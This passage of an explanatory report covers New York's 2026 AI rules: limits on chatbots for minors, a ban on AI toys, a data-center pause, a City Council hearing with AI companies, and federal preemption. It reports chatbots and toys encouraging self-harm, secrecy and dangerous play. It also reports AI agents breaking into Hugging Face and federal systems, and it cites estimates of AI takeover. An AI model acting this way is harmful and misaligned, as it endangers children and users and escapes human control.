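Only the attorney general can sue under the law. She can ask a court to order the company to stop the violation, refund users, give up its profits and pay damages. The court can also order the company to destroy data it obtained illegally and any algorithm trained on that data. A developer could therefore lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which would be far worse than a fine.

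The law allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation but doesn't define a violation. For a chatbot that sends ten flattering messages to each of 1,000 children, the maximum fine is $250 million if every message counts, $25 million if each child counts once, and $25,000 if the faulty design counts as a single violation. The law forbids providing unsafe features "to a covered user", so the most natural reading is probably one violation per child.

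An earlier version would have let injured people sue as well and seek punitive damages. The Business Council argued that this would attract lawyers looking for settlements, and that enforcement by the attorney general was more appropriate. The legislature removed the right to sue, along with a ban on chatbots using "I", "my" and "me".

The Business Council asked for a period in which companies could fix mistakes before facing any penalty, like the 90 days in the AI Labor Information Act, but the final bill does not include one.

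### The evidence on chatbots and teenagers

The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, influenced legislators most. His family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT raised the subject of suicide much more often than Adam did and made his suicidal thoughts seem normal (Gioino, 2026, *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*). His mother, Maria Raine, came to Albany in May to meet legislators, and Gonzalez introduced her on the Senate floor. Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, cited the case when his chamber passed it (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

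Gonzalez's committee also cited lawsuits over children's use of chatbots, some involving deaths, that Google and the chatbot company Character.AI had just settled (the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*). Because the cases were settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Limits on children's chatbots could affect many young people. Common Sense Media found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. In a June 2026 study by the research organization RAND, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

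These figures measure use, and the lawsuits concern a small number of terrible cases. Neither shows how often chatbots harm or help troubled teenagers. The evidence is enough to justify the bans on encouraging suicide or secrecy, which take nothing away from ordinary users. It is weaker support for banning opinions and unprompted questions about feelings, since some of the one in five who turn to chatbots for support may benefit from them.

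More evidence may come from the courts. Eight states sued OpenAI in October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents about problems. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

### Is the law too broad?

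The Business Council mainly objects that the law treats useful tools like dangerous ones. Its example is an AI tutor telling a student, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The final bill probably still forbids that sentence because it expresses an opinion, even if it isn't flattery. But the tutor could instead say that the answer is right and the second step is especially clear, so the student would lose little.

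The memory rule is a more serious problem for schools. A reading app may need to remember that a student has dyslexia, which is arguably health information, and the law has no exemption for education. The council says the rule would damage accessibility features, among other things. The state could solve this with a narrow exception for settings that a student or parent chooses.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, thinks several categories are too vague. She told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "Great question!" might be flattery or just politeness. The attorney general can clarify the terms by rule, and cautious companies will probably cut such phrases in the meantime.

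California took a different approach in September with a new law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. An audit can find a danger that nobody thought to list. But New York's law is easier for parents to use, because a parent can read a conversation, see that the chatbot told a child to keep secrets, and complain through the website that the attorney general must set up.

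The Business Council also wanted the state to wait. New York already had a law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, and the attorney general had barely had time to enforce it. That law requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Hochul sent AI companies an open letter about it when it took effect (WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025)). Waiting would have shown how well the reminders work, but they seem unlikely to be enough for a lonely 13-year-old, who may know that the chatbot is a machine and still become attached to it.

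### The free-speech objection

The council says the bill raises constitutional concerns but doesn't explain them. Its argument is probably that the bill would restrict speech because of its content. The US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors on that ground in 2011. In 2025, however, it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

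New York's ban on sexually explicit chats with children, backed by age checks, therefore seems fairly likely to survive a legal challenge. The bans on flattery and opinions are more vulnerable, because the First Amendment protects both when people express them, and minors have a right to hear most lawful speech. The state could argue that it is regulating the design of a product that misleads children. A federal judge in Florida gave that argument some support in 2025 by declining to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a case against Character.AI. The ruling was preliminary, and other courts don't have to follow it.

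Hochul's position is a little awkward because, within weeks of signing this law, she vetoed the bill on AI accuracy warnings, partly on free-speech grounds. A one-line warning seems a much lighter burden than a list of things a chatbot may not say. Her better defense is that the chatbot law protects children, and courts allow more restrictions for that purpose.

### The ban on AI toys

In March, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, proposed a pause on sales of chatbot toys. He said there was "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it, according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids' toys* (2026). At the time, Hochul's office would not say whether she supported it. She signed the bill on 24 November at a toy store in Harlem.

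The ban covers making, distributing and selling the toys in New York, including online. Families can keep the toys they already have. The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and expires five years later. Because it starts after the holiday season, she could only warn parents to be careful about what they bought.

The New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), the bill as passed, defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with a built-in AI companion. It uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products designed for play by children aged 12 or younger. Its definition of an AI companion comes from New York's 2025 companion law and is much narrower than the one in the new chatbot law. It covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about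 feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue.

That leaves a large gap. A talking robot that answers any question but erases its memory when a child switches it off doesn't seem to meet the definition, so the company selling it could argue that it is legal. The chatbot law would still apply and would stop the robot from claiming to be the child's friend. But neither law clearly forbids it from telling a six-year-old where to find matches, one of the dangers that Hochul's office cited when she signed the ban.

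Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. The ban applies to everyone, but the bill lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", defined as somebody who operates or provides an AI companion in a toy. The company running the chatbot clearly qualifies, but a department store might argue that selling the toy does not make it an operator.

### What the toy tests found

The main evidence comes from the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization that publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys and tested four toys with AI chatbots in 2025. 97.5 WCOS's *The Most Dangerous Toys For Sale This Christmas* (2025) reports that a teddy bear called Kumma discussed sexually explicit topics. The bear's maker removed it from the company's website, reportedly for a safety audit. PIRG also found toys that suggested where to find matches or knives and acted sad when a child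 had to stop playing. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) repeats most of these concerns and also reports that a toy's safety limits weakened the longer a child talked to it.

PIRG published another report a week before Hochul signed the ban. One toy described in the report listed places to find knives in the home and explained how to light a match, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

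Gounardes described a test of Miko, a robot that large stores sell for less than $150. When the tester told it about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump, Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) reports this exchange and also says that two US senators had found a public website with thousands of records of Miko's conversations with particular children.

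The test covered four toys and a few conversations, too few to show how often a toy gives dangerous advice, and adults asked the questions. But regulators don't usually wait for injuries before acting on an unsafe toy, such as a doll with a part that comes off and fits in a toddler's throat. A robot that recommends jumping off a roof has a similar kind of defect.

The claims about emotional development are harder to assess. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, warned in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that the toys create false trust and displace time with people. Gounardes's release says that children under five cannot yet tell AI from humans, and that nearly two-thirds of parents worry the toys will reduce time with family and friends. Parents' worries don't show how the toys affect children, and the toys are too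 new for long-term studies of their users.

### The toy makers' response

The Dispute Index reports that the Toy Association, the industry's trade group, opposes moratoriums and wants the state to study AI toys instead. The association is also writing safety guidelines for these toys.

The original bill, the New York State Legislature's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys*, included a study by state agencies, which Gounardes presented as the reason for the temporary ban. His June release names four participants in the study, including DIGIT and the Office of Mental Health. The version the legislature passed left the study out. Unless the state orders one separately, the ban could expire in 2032 without anyone having been required to find out whether the toys can be made safe. The Toy Association has a good point here, and the state can address it without lifting the ban.

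The state could also have set safety requirements and let compliant toys stay on sale, as it did for internet-connected baby monitors in another law Hochul signed with the chatbot bill. New monitors must have a warning label and security features that keep strangers from watching or listening. A similar rule for toys is harder to write, because a maker can test whether a camera is secure but cannot check every answer a chatbot might give. Testing a few thousand conversations would still catch a toy as bad as Kumma.

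For a national company, New York's rules may matter less than the combined effect of New York's and California's. California's governor signed a four-year moratorium on AI toys in September, and it starts on 1 January. The version that passed the California Senate covered toys for anyone under 18, according to the Canadian Toy Association's *AI companion chatbot legislation update*. Mattel, which makes Barbie and Fisher-Price toys, had announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring AI to its toys, and would now have to sell different versions in different states or wait.

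### The halt to large data centers

The popular data-center moratorium restricts the buildings AI runs in rather than what AI does. It lasts until July 2027 unless Hochul ends or extends it.

Gonzalez and her allies had wanted a longer pause. She sponsored a bill with Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles to stop data center permits for three years. New York already had more than 130 data centers operating, according to the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages Wrap* (2026). Another bill on her list dealt with who pays data centers' costs, and a third with their environmental effects.

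The legislature passed data-center legislation, and Gonzalez wrote in mid-October that it was still waiting for Hochul's signature. It is unclear whether Hochul has acted on it since. A statute would be more durable than her order, and it could settle what happens after a pause, for example by making data centers pay for the power lines they need.

A developer that expects to wait two years for a grid connection may lose little from a one-year pause, and can keep buying land and drawing up plans during it. A three-year pause would probably lead some developers to build in other states.

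### Who pays for the electricity

A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 120,000 homes using 600 kilowatt-hours a month each. Gonzalez and Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, argue that this demand raises other customers' bills. It can, depending on how the state divides the costs.

Suppose a utility with a million other customers spends $400 million on lines and substations for a data center and recovers the money over 20 years. Ignoring interest, it recovers $20 million a year. The data center may also pay a share of the existing network's cost that other customers would otherwise have to cover.

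| Who pays for the new lines | Data center's yearly payment toward the existing network | Change in each other customer's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers | None | $20 more |
| Other customers | $30 million | $10 less |
| The data center | $30 million | $30 less |

So developers can be right that a big new customer lowers everyone else's bills. But if the data center in the second row closes after five years, its payments stop, and the other customers still owe $300 million for lines that few people need.

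The price of power itself may matter more. In New York's wholesale market, all generators generally receive the price of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. If data centers force the grid to use costlier plants, raising the price by one cent per kilowatt-hour, a home using 600 kilowatt-hours a month pays $72 more a year. New power plants would bring the price back down, but they take years to build. This is the best argument for a pause, provided the state uses the time to add supply and write rules on costs.

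Laura Shindell, Food & Water Watch's New York director, made roughly that case in May, when she said the state needs "more time to plan how to deal with this enormous industry". More than 100 advocates joined legislators at the Capitol that week to support the three-year bill. They also objected to data centers' noise and use of fresh water. These mainly affect people living nearby, who would not be compensated by cheaper electricity elsewhere in the state.

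A halt to data center construction means lost work for the building trades. A large data center can employ hundreds of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers for two or three years, in well-paid jobs that AI can't easily take over. Few people work there once it opens, so the lasting local benefit is mostly property tax, and towns often waive part of that to attract the project. A small upstate town with a shrinking tax base may still want the project.

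Developers can also argue that stopping construction in New York doesn't reduce the amount of AI in the world. The same computers will probably go to Pennsylvania or Ohio, where the electricity may come from dirtier plants. That weakens the climate argument for a moratorium but doesn't address New Yorkers' concerns about their own electricity bills.

### Gonzalez's case for more regulation

Gonzalez sees chatbots and data centers as parts of the same problem. In May she said technology companies had long enjoyed AI's benefits "while everyday people have paid the price", citing risky tools, automated bias and new data centers. By October she was touring data centers around the state, according to *Kristen Gonzalez and the fight to regulate AI* (Lisa, 2026).

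Her main remaining priority was the New York AI Act, which would regulate high-risk systems that make decisions affecting people's lives. She held a hearing on such systems in January and published a report on them in May, with comments from industry, unions and academics. Her other priorities included bills on software employers use to monitor workers and on chatbots in mental healthcare.

Her argument is most convincing for the AI Act, because the people it would protect have the least choice. Parents can decline to buy an AI toy, but job applicants usually can't refuse to have software screen their applications and may not know it happened. Women at Hochul's August roundtable complained about this, and none of the three bans would help them.

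The mental health bill would keep chatbots out of professional care, but it would not stop the young people in RAND's study from asking ChatGPT for advice, which they often do because it is free and has no waiting list. The chatbot law deals with the dangerous answers they might get. New York would also have to pay for more counselors if it wanted them to talk to a person.

Hochul has moved closer to Gonzalez on regulation since the election. When she signed the toy ban, she said her January address would propose putting independent experts inside AI companies to check that the companies follow the rules.

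## The City Council's questioning of AI companies

On 5 October 2026, six days after Hochul met her commission, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council about the risks of AI. It was the Council's first meeting since 2022 as a Committee of the Whole, which includes all 51 members. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, an online archive from the civic technology group BetaNYC, lists 106 speakers and a running time of just over ten hours.

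Council Speaker Julie Menin called the hearing after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that agents had by then also broken into several federal agencies' systems.

### How the companies came to testify

In mid-September Menin invited the chief executives of the four companies and of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. None of the five testified. By the 25 September deadline, only Meta had agreed to send somebody, so Menin prepared subpoenas for the others, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026).

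| Company | Response | Who testified |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Accepted the invitation | Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation |
| OpenAI | Agreed the day before its subpoena was due | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations |
| Google | Declined, then agreed the day before | Alice Friend, a global director of technology policy |
| Anthropic | Declined, then agreed late the night before | Logan Graham, head of the team that tests models for dangerous abilities |
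| SpaceXAI | Did not answer the invitation and received a subpoena | Nobody |

The Council can ask a state court to enforce a subpoena, and Menin planned to do that with SpaceXAI. It is unclear whether she has.

### What the companies said

Menin asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none of them could. Cahill had no precise framework at hand, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Dwyer said "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was remotely acceptable. Menin called that answer "flippant at best".

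Dwyer was right not to invent a figure, since nobody can reliably calculate one. But the size of the risk matters. The New York City Public Advocate's September report uses a federal definition of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. By that definition, a 20% chance of a catastrophe is twenty times the risk of a 1% chance and would justify much more expensive precautions.

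Dwyer also conceded that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. The RAISE Act does not require them to make such a case. The obvious follow-up question is who would judge whether OpenAI's case was strong enough.

Graham said Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that states and cities had a part in it. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that company witnesses were open to some of the Council's ideas.

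Jumaane Williams, the public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist the hardest, and why. This was a better question than Menin's, because a company can answer it without a forecast and the answer would show legislators where a rule would change the company's behavior. His office's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026) includes the question but no replies.

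### What former employees added

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, came voluntarily. He thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI, which could end in human extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Both estimates are informed guesses.

The former employees' claims about how the companies work are easier to check. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer review it very carefully. Anthropic has since confirmed the first claim about its own code, reporting in a securities filing that its model wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. The second claim is more worrying, and the Council could ask each company how much of that code a person reads before anyone uses it.

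Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, said OpenAI had taken days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If so, a 72-hour reporting deadline is less strict than it sounds, because the 72 hours start only when a company has reason to believe an incident occurred. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he did not witness the attack as an employee.

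Turner described a failure of internal oversight. He had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and safeguards for a deal with the Pentagon. According to Turner, Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

Some critics talked about extinction, but a lawyer from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, urged the Council to deal with harms New Yorkers already face, according to EPIC (2026).

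### The ten bills

The Council was considering ten bills, most of which it had published on 25 September. Each has an introduction number, or "Intro" for short.

| Bill | Who it covers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Intro 2602 | Anyone who markets, sells or deploys an AI model in the city | Require approval by an outside validator and a kill switch that a person operates; $25,000 penalty per instance |
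| Intro 2600 | AI companies | Let people sue when weak safeguards allow somebody to misuse a model and harm them |
| Intro 2603 | AI companies | Require disclosures about AI tools and ban misleading safety claims |
| Intro 2605 | Whistleblowers | Pay them a share of the fines the city recovers |
| Incident reporting | City contractors | Require reports of AI safety incidents within 24 hours |
| Workforce reporting | City agencies | Require reports on how AI affects their staff |
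| Deepfakes | People or companies that generate them | Ban deceptive ones |

The rest of the package apparently deals with chatbots and AI advertisements, since the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the bills define both terms too broadly. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) also mentions possible criminal penalties.

The Council does not appear to have voted on any of the ten bills by early December. A bill needs 26 votes to pass, after which Mayor Zohran Mamdani has 30 days to sign or veto it. Menin has shown that she can get technology bills through. On 12 November, the Council passed her ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge people different prices. She had rejected objections from companies such as Uber, according to *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026).

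Menin's own Intro 2602 is the most ambitious of the ten. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an article on a New York technology site, explains that validators would check a model's data, bias, outputs, privacy and security, and anything else the city's Cyber Command asked for. Menin has said that when many agents act together, the penalty would apply to each one. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so an attack by that many could cost their owner $17.5 million, more than five times the RAISE Act's highest penalty for a single violation.

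The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test and the bill applies to models that a company markets, sells or deploys in the city. It would affect ordinary products more, though these rarely break into other systems. AlleyWatch asks whether a Brooklyn accounting firm that uses an AI assistant has "deployed" the underlying model. If so, the firm would need a validation that it cannot arrange, because it has no access to the model. The Council could fix this by requiring validation only from the company that supplies the model.

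The validator would face the same $25,000 penalty as the business. That would give validators a good reason to check carefully, but it could also leave few of them willing to approve anything, especially before the city has written its standards.

If a scammer tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safety limits and took $20,000 from someone, Intro 2600 would let the victim sue the chatbot's developer as well as the scammer, who may be impossible to find. The victim would still have to show that the harm was foreseeable and the safeguards unreasonable.

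The whistleblower payments would be the first of their kind in the country, according to WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI*. A 10% share of a $17.5 million fine, for example, would be $1.75 million, enough to make up for a lost job. But the city would pay only when it collected a fine, so an engineer who reported a danger that broke no city law would get nothing. The attorney general's portal for AI workers offers no reward.

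### What a city can regulate

New York's constitution lets cities make local laws for their residents' safety and welfare, provided those laws do not conflict with state law. Courts can also strike down a local law when the state legislature has claimed sole authority to regulate the subject.

Intro 2602 is the most vulnerable to that challenge. The final version of the RAISE Act lets developers release frontier models without anyone's approval, so a developer could argue that the city was forbidding what the state had chosen to allow. The city could answer that the state law is about catastrophes and does not cover bias and privacy in everyday software. That answer works for a medical chatbot but less well for a kill switch on a frontier model. California avoided the problem by barring its cities from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

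The city can set some conditions for AI that companies in other states sell to New Yorkers, unless federal law overrides them. This follows from a 2023 decision in which the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, although most of the farms were outside California.

The city has the most freedom over what it buys. In November 2025 the Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package that creates an office to oversee city agencies' AI and a public list of every AI tool they use, StateScoop reports. Under Menin's part of the package, the office sets minimum standards for buying and using AI that affects the public (New York City Council, 2025). The contractor bill would build on these standards and is probably the easiest of the ten bills to defend in court. Its 24-hour deadline is shorter than the state's usual 72 hours.

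### The city's law on hiring software

New York City has already tried outside checks on private companies' software. In 2021 the Council passed Local Law 144, the first law in the country to cover tools that score or screen job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

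The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it recommends 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's ratio is 28 divided by 40, or 0.7. The employer has to publish that figure but can keep using the software, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each repeat violation.

Compliance with the law looks poor. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers' websites soon after enforcement began in July 2023 and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an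 employer that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

The state comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in the law's first two years of enforcement. Its staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department.

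Two complaints is very few for a city this size. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations. Intro 2602 could fail in the same way, because customers cannot see whether anyone has validated a chatbot. A public register of validated models and the whistleblower payments would both help. The department would also need staff who understand the software, which higher fines would not provide.

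### The public advocate's recommendations

Williams's report recommends closer oversight of the city's contracts with AI vendors, strong data privacy protections, and ongoing public education and training for residents and for workers in jobs exposed to AI. Closer contract oversight fits well with the city's legal powers and with the contractor bill. Training is also a subject for Hochul's commission, though the city could start by training its own clerks.

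At the hearing, Williams went further than those three recommendations. He wanted government to limit people's exposure to AI until companies had shown it to be safe, and to limit its use in the most critical systems. Two-thirds of New Yorkers already use chatbots, so the first proposal is more practical for new uses, such as letting AI agents operate the water supply.

### Can the city regulate AI and still attract it?

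Menin wants New York to remain the "AI capital of the world" and says regulation would help, because people need "to have faith in the product itself". In *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), she says that the city regulates everything from barbershops to nail salons. She used to head the city's consumer protection department and has taught a course on what cities should do when Washington fails to act.

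AlleyWatch replies that a barbershop has an address in the city, but developers may build an AI model in one state, run it in another and update it constantly. If Chicago and Boston wrote different rules, a company would have to satisfy each city's rules. The Chamber of Commerce makes a similar complaint and says the Council should first ask whether the RAISE Act has made its bills unnecessary.

The critics have a stronger case about small companies. If validating a product costs $100,000, that is about $7,100 per employee for a startup with 14 employees, but about $7 per New York employee for Google, which has roughly 14,000 in the state. AlleyWatch expects some startups to block New York customers or delay launching there, which would leave the market to the companies the Council worries about most.

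One precedent for delays is Meta's AI assistant, which reached the European Union in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, following a dispute with privacy regulators. New York City is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by skipping it.

Menin has the better case on offices and jobs. Whether the bills apply depends on where a company sells its product, so moving to Austin would not exempt it, as AlleyWatch itself points out. Her claim about trust is weaker. New Yorkers mostly view AI unfavorably but use it anyway, which suggests that distrust is not holding the industry back much. Local Law 144 can't settle the argument, because few employers seem to follow it and it therefore gives them little reason to leave.

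### What a hearing can find out that a commission can't

The Council got three of the four companies to testify by threatening subpoenas, which Hochul's commission cannot do. The sworn testimony is also public, so anyone can compare Dwyer's statement about control with OpenAI's later actions.

Testifying under oath makes lying risky, but witnesses can still say they don't know. With 106 speakers sharing ten hours, each gets less than six minutes on average, which leaves little time for follow-up questions. The commission has months, and employers might tell it privately how many clerks they have stopped replacing, which few would volunteer on camera.

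The Council can also subpoena documents, which would answer some of its questions better than testimony. OpenAI's records from July should show when its staff first noticed the attack on Hugging Face and how long they took to stop it. The Council could also help the commission by obtaining and sharing developers' data on the office tasks customers hand over to AI.

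## Whether Washington can override New York's rules

Congress could override most of New York's AI rules but had not done so by early December 2026, and President Trump cannot do it alone. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, a principle lawyers call preemption.

Congress can preempt, or override, state rules by expressly banning them or by passing a law that conflicts with them. For example, if a federal statute required developers to keep safety incidents secret and New York required them to report those incidents, a developer could not obey both, so the federal statute would override New York's rule. A federal agency can also preempt state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. Courts settle disputes over whether a federal statute or regulation preempts a state rule.

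Trump has tried to discourage state regulation with an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

### What the order does

The order sets a policy of having a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and gives federal officials seven tasks.

| Part of the order | Task | Deadline |
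|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The US attorney general sets up a group whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Review of state laws | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" ones | 11 March 2026 |
| Broadband money | The department makes states on the list ineligible for part of a federal program | 11 March 2026 |
| Other grants | Agencies consider denying discretionary grants to states with such laws, unless they agree not to enforce them | None |
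| Reporting standard | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list appears |
| Deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers | 11 March 2026 |
| Proposal to Congress | White House advisers draft a law that would preempt conflicting state laws | None |

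The Justice Department set up the task force with a memo on 9 January, according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, mentions that the administration also produced a legislative framework in March.

The Commerce Department's list matters more than either, because the broadband condition and the FCC's deadline both depend on it. The department had still not published the list more than a month after it was due, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It is unclear whether the department has published it since.

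New York has reason to expect the RAISE Act to be on the list of state laws required by the executive order. The list must include laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and companies could raise that objection against the RAISE Act. A leaked draft of the order also criticized California's similar law and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, but the final version left that out. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought the change made it probable, rather than virtually certain, that the administration would target such laws.

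In February two Republican congressmen, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the department to list the RAISE Act. They argued that the law's broad reach made New York a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reports.

The order bars the proposal to Congress from preempting state laws on child safety, a state's own use of AI, or data centers (apart from general changes to permitting). As Bullock points out, these exemptions cover only the proposal. The task force could still sue over New York's chatbot law.

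### Why the order leaves state laws in force

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a statute, and this one requires them to stay within existing law. Bullock is right that it neither preempts any state law nor purports to, although the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes it as asserting federal preemption. A developer that ignores the RAISE Act in January could not cite the order as a defense.

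Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells who advises companies on AI rules, told S&P Global that a company should keep complying with a state law until a district court blocks it.

The two agencies' tasks are unlikely to change this soon. An FTC policy statement is only the agency's opinion of the law, and courts can disagree with it. The statement also has little bearing on New York's main rules, since none of them requires a model to give a false answer. The chatbot law forbids chatbots from suggesting to children that they are human, which is a common deception. An FCC regulation could preempt state law, but Congress gave the FCC power over communications such as telephone service and broadcasting. The agency would have to convince a court that this power covers AI developers' safety reports.

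### The threat to federal money

The broadband program, known as BEAD, is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The Trump administration cut the cost of building networks, leaving about $21 billion for other uses. The order would deny this remaining money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

Bullock considers this the part of the order most likely to influence states, but New York has relatively little money at stake. The federal government originally allocated it about $665 million for all purposes, or roughly 0.25% of one year's state budget. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) puts West Virginia's share of the remaining money alone at about 2.8% of its budget. The threat therefore puts the most pressure on small rural states, many of them Republican.

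The condition may also be illegal. McGrail, who works for an AI safety advocacy group, notes that Congress fixed each state's share by formula. The Commerce Department can reject a state's plan for spending its share, for example because the costs are too high, but the statute never mentions AI. The Supreme Court has held that Congress must state the conditions on a grant unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting.

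That argument is convincing, but New York might have trouble getting a court to rule on it. Under the statute, challenges go to a single federal court in Washington, which must uphold the department's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A state would have to argue that this protection doesn't cover decisions outside the department's powers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators on 10 February that the department would spend the money "according to the statute". When a senator asked how the AI order fitted with that statute, Lutnick said he wasn't familiar enough with the matter to answer. The administration does not appear to have withheld any money from New York over its AI laws.

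### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The federal government does not appear to have sued New York over an AI law either. Its first court action over a state AI law was against Colorado, whose 2024 law would require companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment.

Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, claiming among other things that the law violated its freedom of speech. According to Jenner & Block, the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law denies people equal protection because it requires companies to prevent even unintended differences between races or sexes but exempts some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's was the only state law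 Trump's order had singled out.

Three days later a magistrate judge paused the case and the law's enforcement. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had asked for the pause because legislators might rewrite the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Under the order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), xAI had until 28 days after the state adopted new rules or a new law to ask for an injunction. The pause therefore did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It is unclear what has happened in the case since.

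The equal protection argument would not work against the RAISE Act, which has nothing to do with race or sex. New York City's law on hiring software is closer to Colorado's, but it does not require employers to change the results. Gonzalez's proposed New York AI Act would be more vulnerable to the argument if it required companies to prevent unequal outcomes.

Jenner & Block notes that the Justice Department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. This is a little surprising, because interference with interstate commerce is the first legal ground the order suggests to the task force.

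Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### How three New York rules might fare

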